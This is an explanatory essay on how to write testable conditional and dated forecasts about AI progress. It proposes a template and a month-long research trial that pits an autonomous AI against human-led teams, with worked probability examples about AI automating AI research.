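A condition lets people test what follows from an event without also testing when the event comes, so the forecast is still worth testing if the event is ten years late. Conditions also make forecasts more useful for decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that a policymaker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance, so they recommend asking how forecasts differ under different policies.

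A forecast that depends on a condition can't be scored if the condition is never met. People may also disagree about whether it has been met. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major American city would arrive no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he didn't count it because people help the cars remotely.

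Brooks had already set this standard in his 2019 review, which said that a driverless car must have nobody operating it, even remotely. Remote help also matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many requested human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. However, telling a car to ignore a broken signal is not quite the same as operating it. If Waymo's service had been the condition for another forecast, such as one about taxi drivers' jobs, people would disagree about whether that forecast's time period had begun.

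Unusual circumstances can also trigger a condition and make the test misleading. Suppose someone had forecast that once electric cars passed 10 per cent of American car sales, they would pass 20 per cent within two years. Electric cars reached a record 10.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, mainly because buyers were rushing to claim a tax credit that ended in September. Their share then fell. If the condition had required an average of 10 per cent over four quarters, the two-year period would not have started.

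Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against responses that start automatically, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and people dispute their significance when AI crosses them. AI has already passed professional exams without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger for a review is easier to defend than one for a fixed response, though it also makes doing nothing easier.

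### A template

A forecast that uses both conditions and dates needs the five parts of a conditional forecast, plus a second probability and a date for admitting that nothing has happened.

- **Condition, threshold and measurer.** Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, contrasts "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute, with "an AI system will never beat a human at Go". The measurer has to exist as well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for writing questions that warn against relying on a report from "Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", because such a report may never appear.
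- **Outcome.** This should be a number or an event that two strangers would judge in the same way. The same instructions require the current value of any number in the question, so that readers can see how large a change the forecaster expects.
- **Time allowed.** This runs from the day the condition is met.
- **Probability with and without the condition.** If the two are equal, the condition is irrelevant to the outcome. The condition and the outcome can have separate deadlines, as in the pair about Bing and Alphabet on Metaculus, which gave Bing until March 2024 and Alphabet until 2025.
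- **Mechanism and an earlier sign of it.** The sign should appear well before the outcome does.
- **What would refute it.** The forecaster should say how many failures, or which kind, would make them give up the mechanism.
- **Review date.** If the condition hasn't been met by this date, the forecaster records that and states a new probability. People forget to do this. Carlini's forecasting site therefore offers to email participants their old answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

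Forecasters can use earlier signs to correct their forecasts long before any deadline. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, had expected AI to complete easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test set. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author reports that the real factor was around 20 and admits the error. He therefore changed his estimate of how useful AI already was for AI research, and with it his forecast of that year's progress.

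### Deciding what "automate research" means

People often make claims like "AI agents will soon automate research" that they can rarely check. "Research" might mean looking up papers or running a laboratory, so the forecaster should first choose a field, in this case AI research. "Automate" is harder to define because several standards for it already exist.

OpenAI has used a low standard for automated research. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) covers the company's announcement in September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by that month. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Ammon News'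 2026 reprint of the article). OpenAI set the goal, defined it and decided that it had met it. People could say that AI had automated research by this standard while humans still chose what to study.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a much higher standard. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. The author interprets that term to include AI that advances AI research without human help at least as fast as people would. He will consider the prediction false if AI obviously can't do this or comparable work in other fields by the start of July 2027. He guesses that Anthropic gave the prediction a probability of about 50 per cent, and he gives it 6 per cent.

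The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for either standard. Redwood's author notes that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20 to 40 per cent faster when AI was already writing perhaps most of their code.

For 2027, the authors of the State of AI Report have predicted that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models with equal time and compute, while setting its own agenda. This is a better basis, because a contest can settle it. A forecaster could turn it into a research trial with these rules:

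- An AI system working without human help competes with human-led teams on 20 AI research projects, each lasting a month.
- Both sides have the same compute, and the human-led teams may use the same AI.
- An outside evaluator, such as METR, chooses the projects and judges the results without knowing which side produced them.
- The AI passes if it wins at least 10 projects.

Using this many projects limits the effect of luck. An AI that wins 30 per cent of such projects in the long run would pass only about 5 per cent of trials. An AI exactly as good as the human-led teams would pass 59 per cent, so a single failure wouldn't show that it was worse.

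### Four versions of the forecast

The probabilities in these versions are invented.

The dated version is *An AI system will pass the research trial by the end of 2028 (60 per cent).* It fails if no system passes by then, which might be because AI isn't good enough, but might also be because of a chip shortage or a new law. Twenty month-long projects with human teams are also expensive, so perhaps no one will pay for a trial. The forecaster should void the forecast if nobody holds one by the deadline, because otherwise sceptics would win by default.

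A conditional forecast could be *If an AI system passes the research trial, its developer's algorithms will improve at least twice as fast within two years (50 per cent)*. The measure could be how much compute the developer needs to reach a fixed loss on private text. If that compute fell to a third in the year before the trial, it would have to fall to a ninth in some twelve-month period afterwards for the forecast to come true. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the mechanism, citing economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Five years of progress in six months would be a tenfold speed-up, so a doubling would support only a weak version of this claim.

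This version fails if a system passes and the doubling doesn't follow within two years. The developer could blame a lack of compute for experiments, unless the forecast states how much compute it assumes. If no system ever passes, the forecast is void.

A forecast can predict which of two events will happen first: *An AI system will pass the research trial before employment in American office and administrative jobs falls to half its 2026 level (85 per cent).* This forecast is wrong if employment halves first, and it stays open while neither has happened. The comparison is slightly unfair because the government publishes employment figures every month, whereas an AI might be able to pass for a year before anyone holds a trial. Holding the trial at least twice a year would reduce this problem.

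This forecast combines dates and conditions: *An AI system will pass the research trial by the end of 2028 (60 per cent). If one does, its developer's algorithms will improve at least twice as fast within two years (50 per cent). If none does, at least one leading developer's algorithms will improve twice as fast in 2029 or 2030 as in 2028 (15 per cent).* If someone holds a trial, the forecast has four possible results, and we will know which one occurred by the end of 2030.

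| Result | Probability | The date | The mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass, then a doubling | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Met | Supported |
| A pass, but no doubling | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Met | Counts against it |
| No pass, but a doubling anyway | 0.4 × 0.15 = 6% | Missed | Something else sped up research, or the trial was too hard |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.85 = 34% | Missed | Untested |

The dated forecast alone gives the same result for the first two rows, although they have opposite implications for how fast AI will improve next. In the last two rows, which have a combined probability of 40 per cent, the condition has not been met, so the conditional forecast alone could not yet be scored.

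The forecaster also has to say what results would lead them to abandon the forecast. If each developer has a 50 per cent chance of a doubling, two in a row would fail to show one a quarter of the time, even if the forecast were well calibrated. Four in a row would fail only about 6 per cent of the time, but there may not be four developers to observe. A more realistic rule is to lower the probability to a stated figure after each failure, and to drop the mechanism if progress fails to speed up even where compute was plentiful.

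An earlier sign might be that an AI wins at least five out of 20 week-long projects by the end of 2027. Redwood's author derived similar signs for Anthropic's prediction by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He estimated that AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them only twice as fast, so progress was already behind this path nearly a year before the date on which the author would call the prediction false. Such signs are more binding when forecasters publish their own. Anthropic never endorsed this path, so it could say that it expected a later jump.

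On 31 December 2028, the forecaster records whether a system has passed. If none has, the forecaster scores the 60 per cent forecast, keeps it in the record, and can publish a new date with a new probability. If a system first passes in 2031, a new two-year period can start then for the 50 per cent forecast, so the mechanism can still be tested. The forecaster should say at the outset whether a pause imposed by law voids the date or counts as a miss, because the people most worried about automated research are also the most likely to campaign for such a pause.
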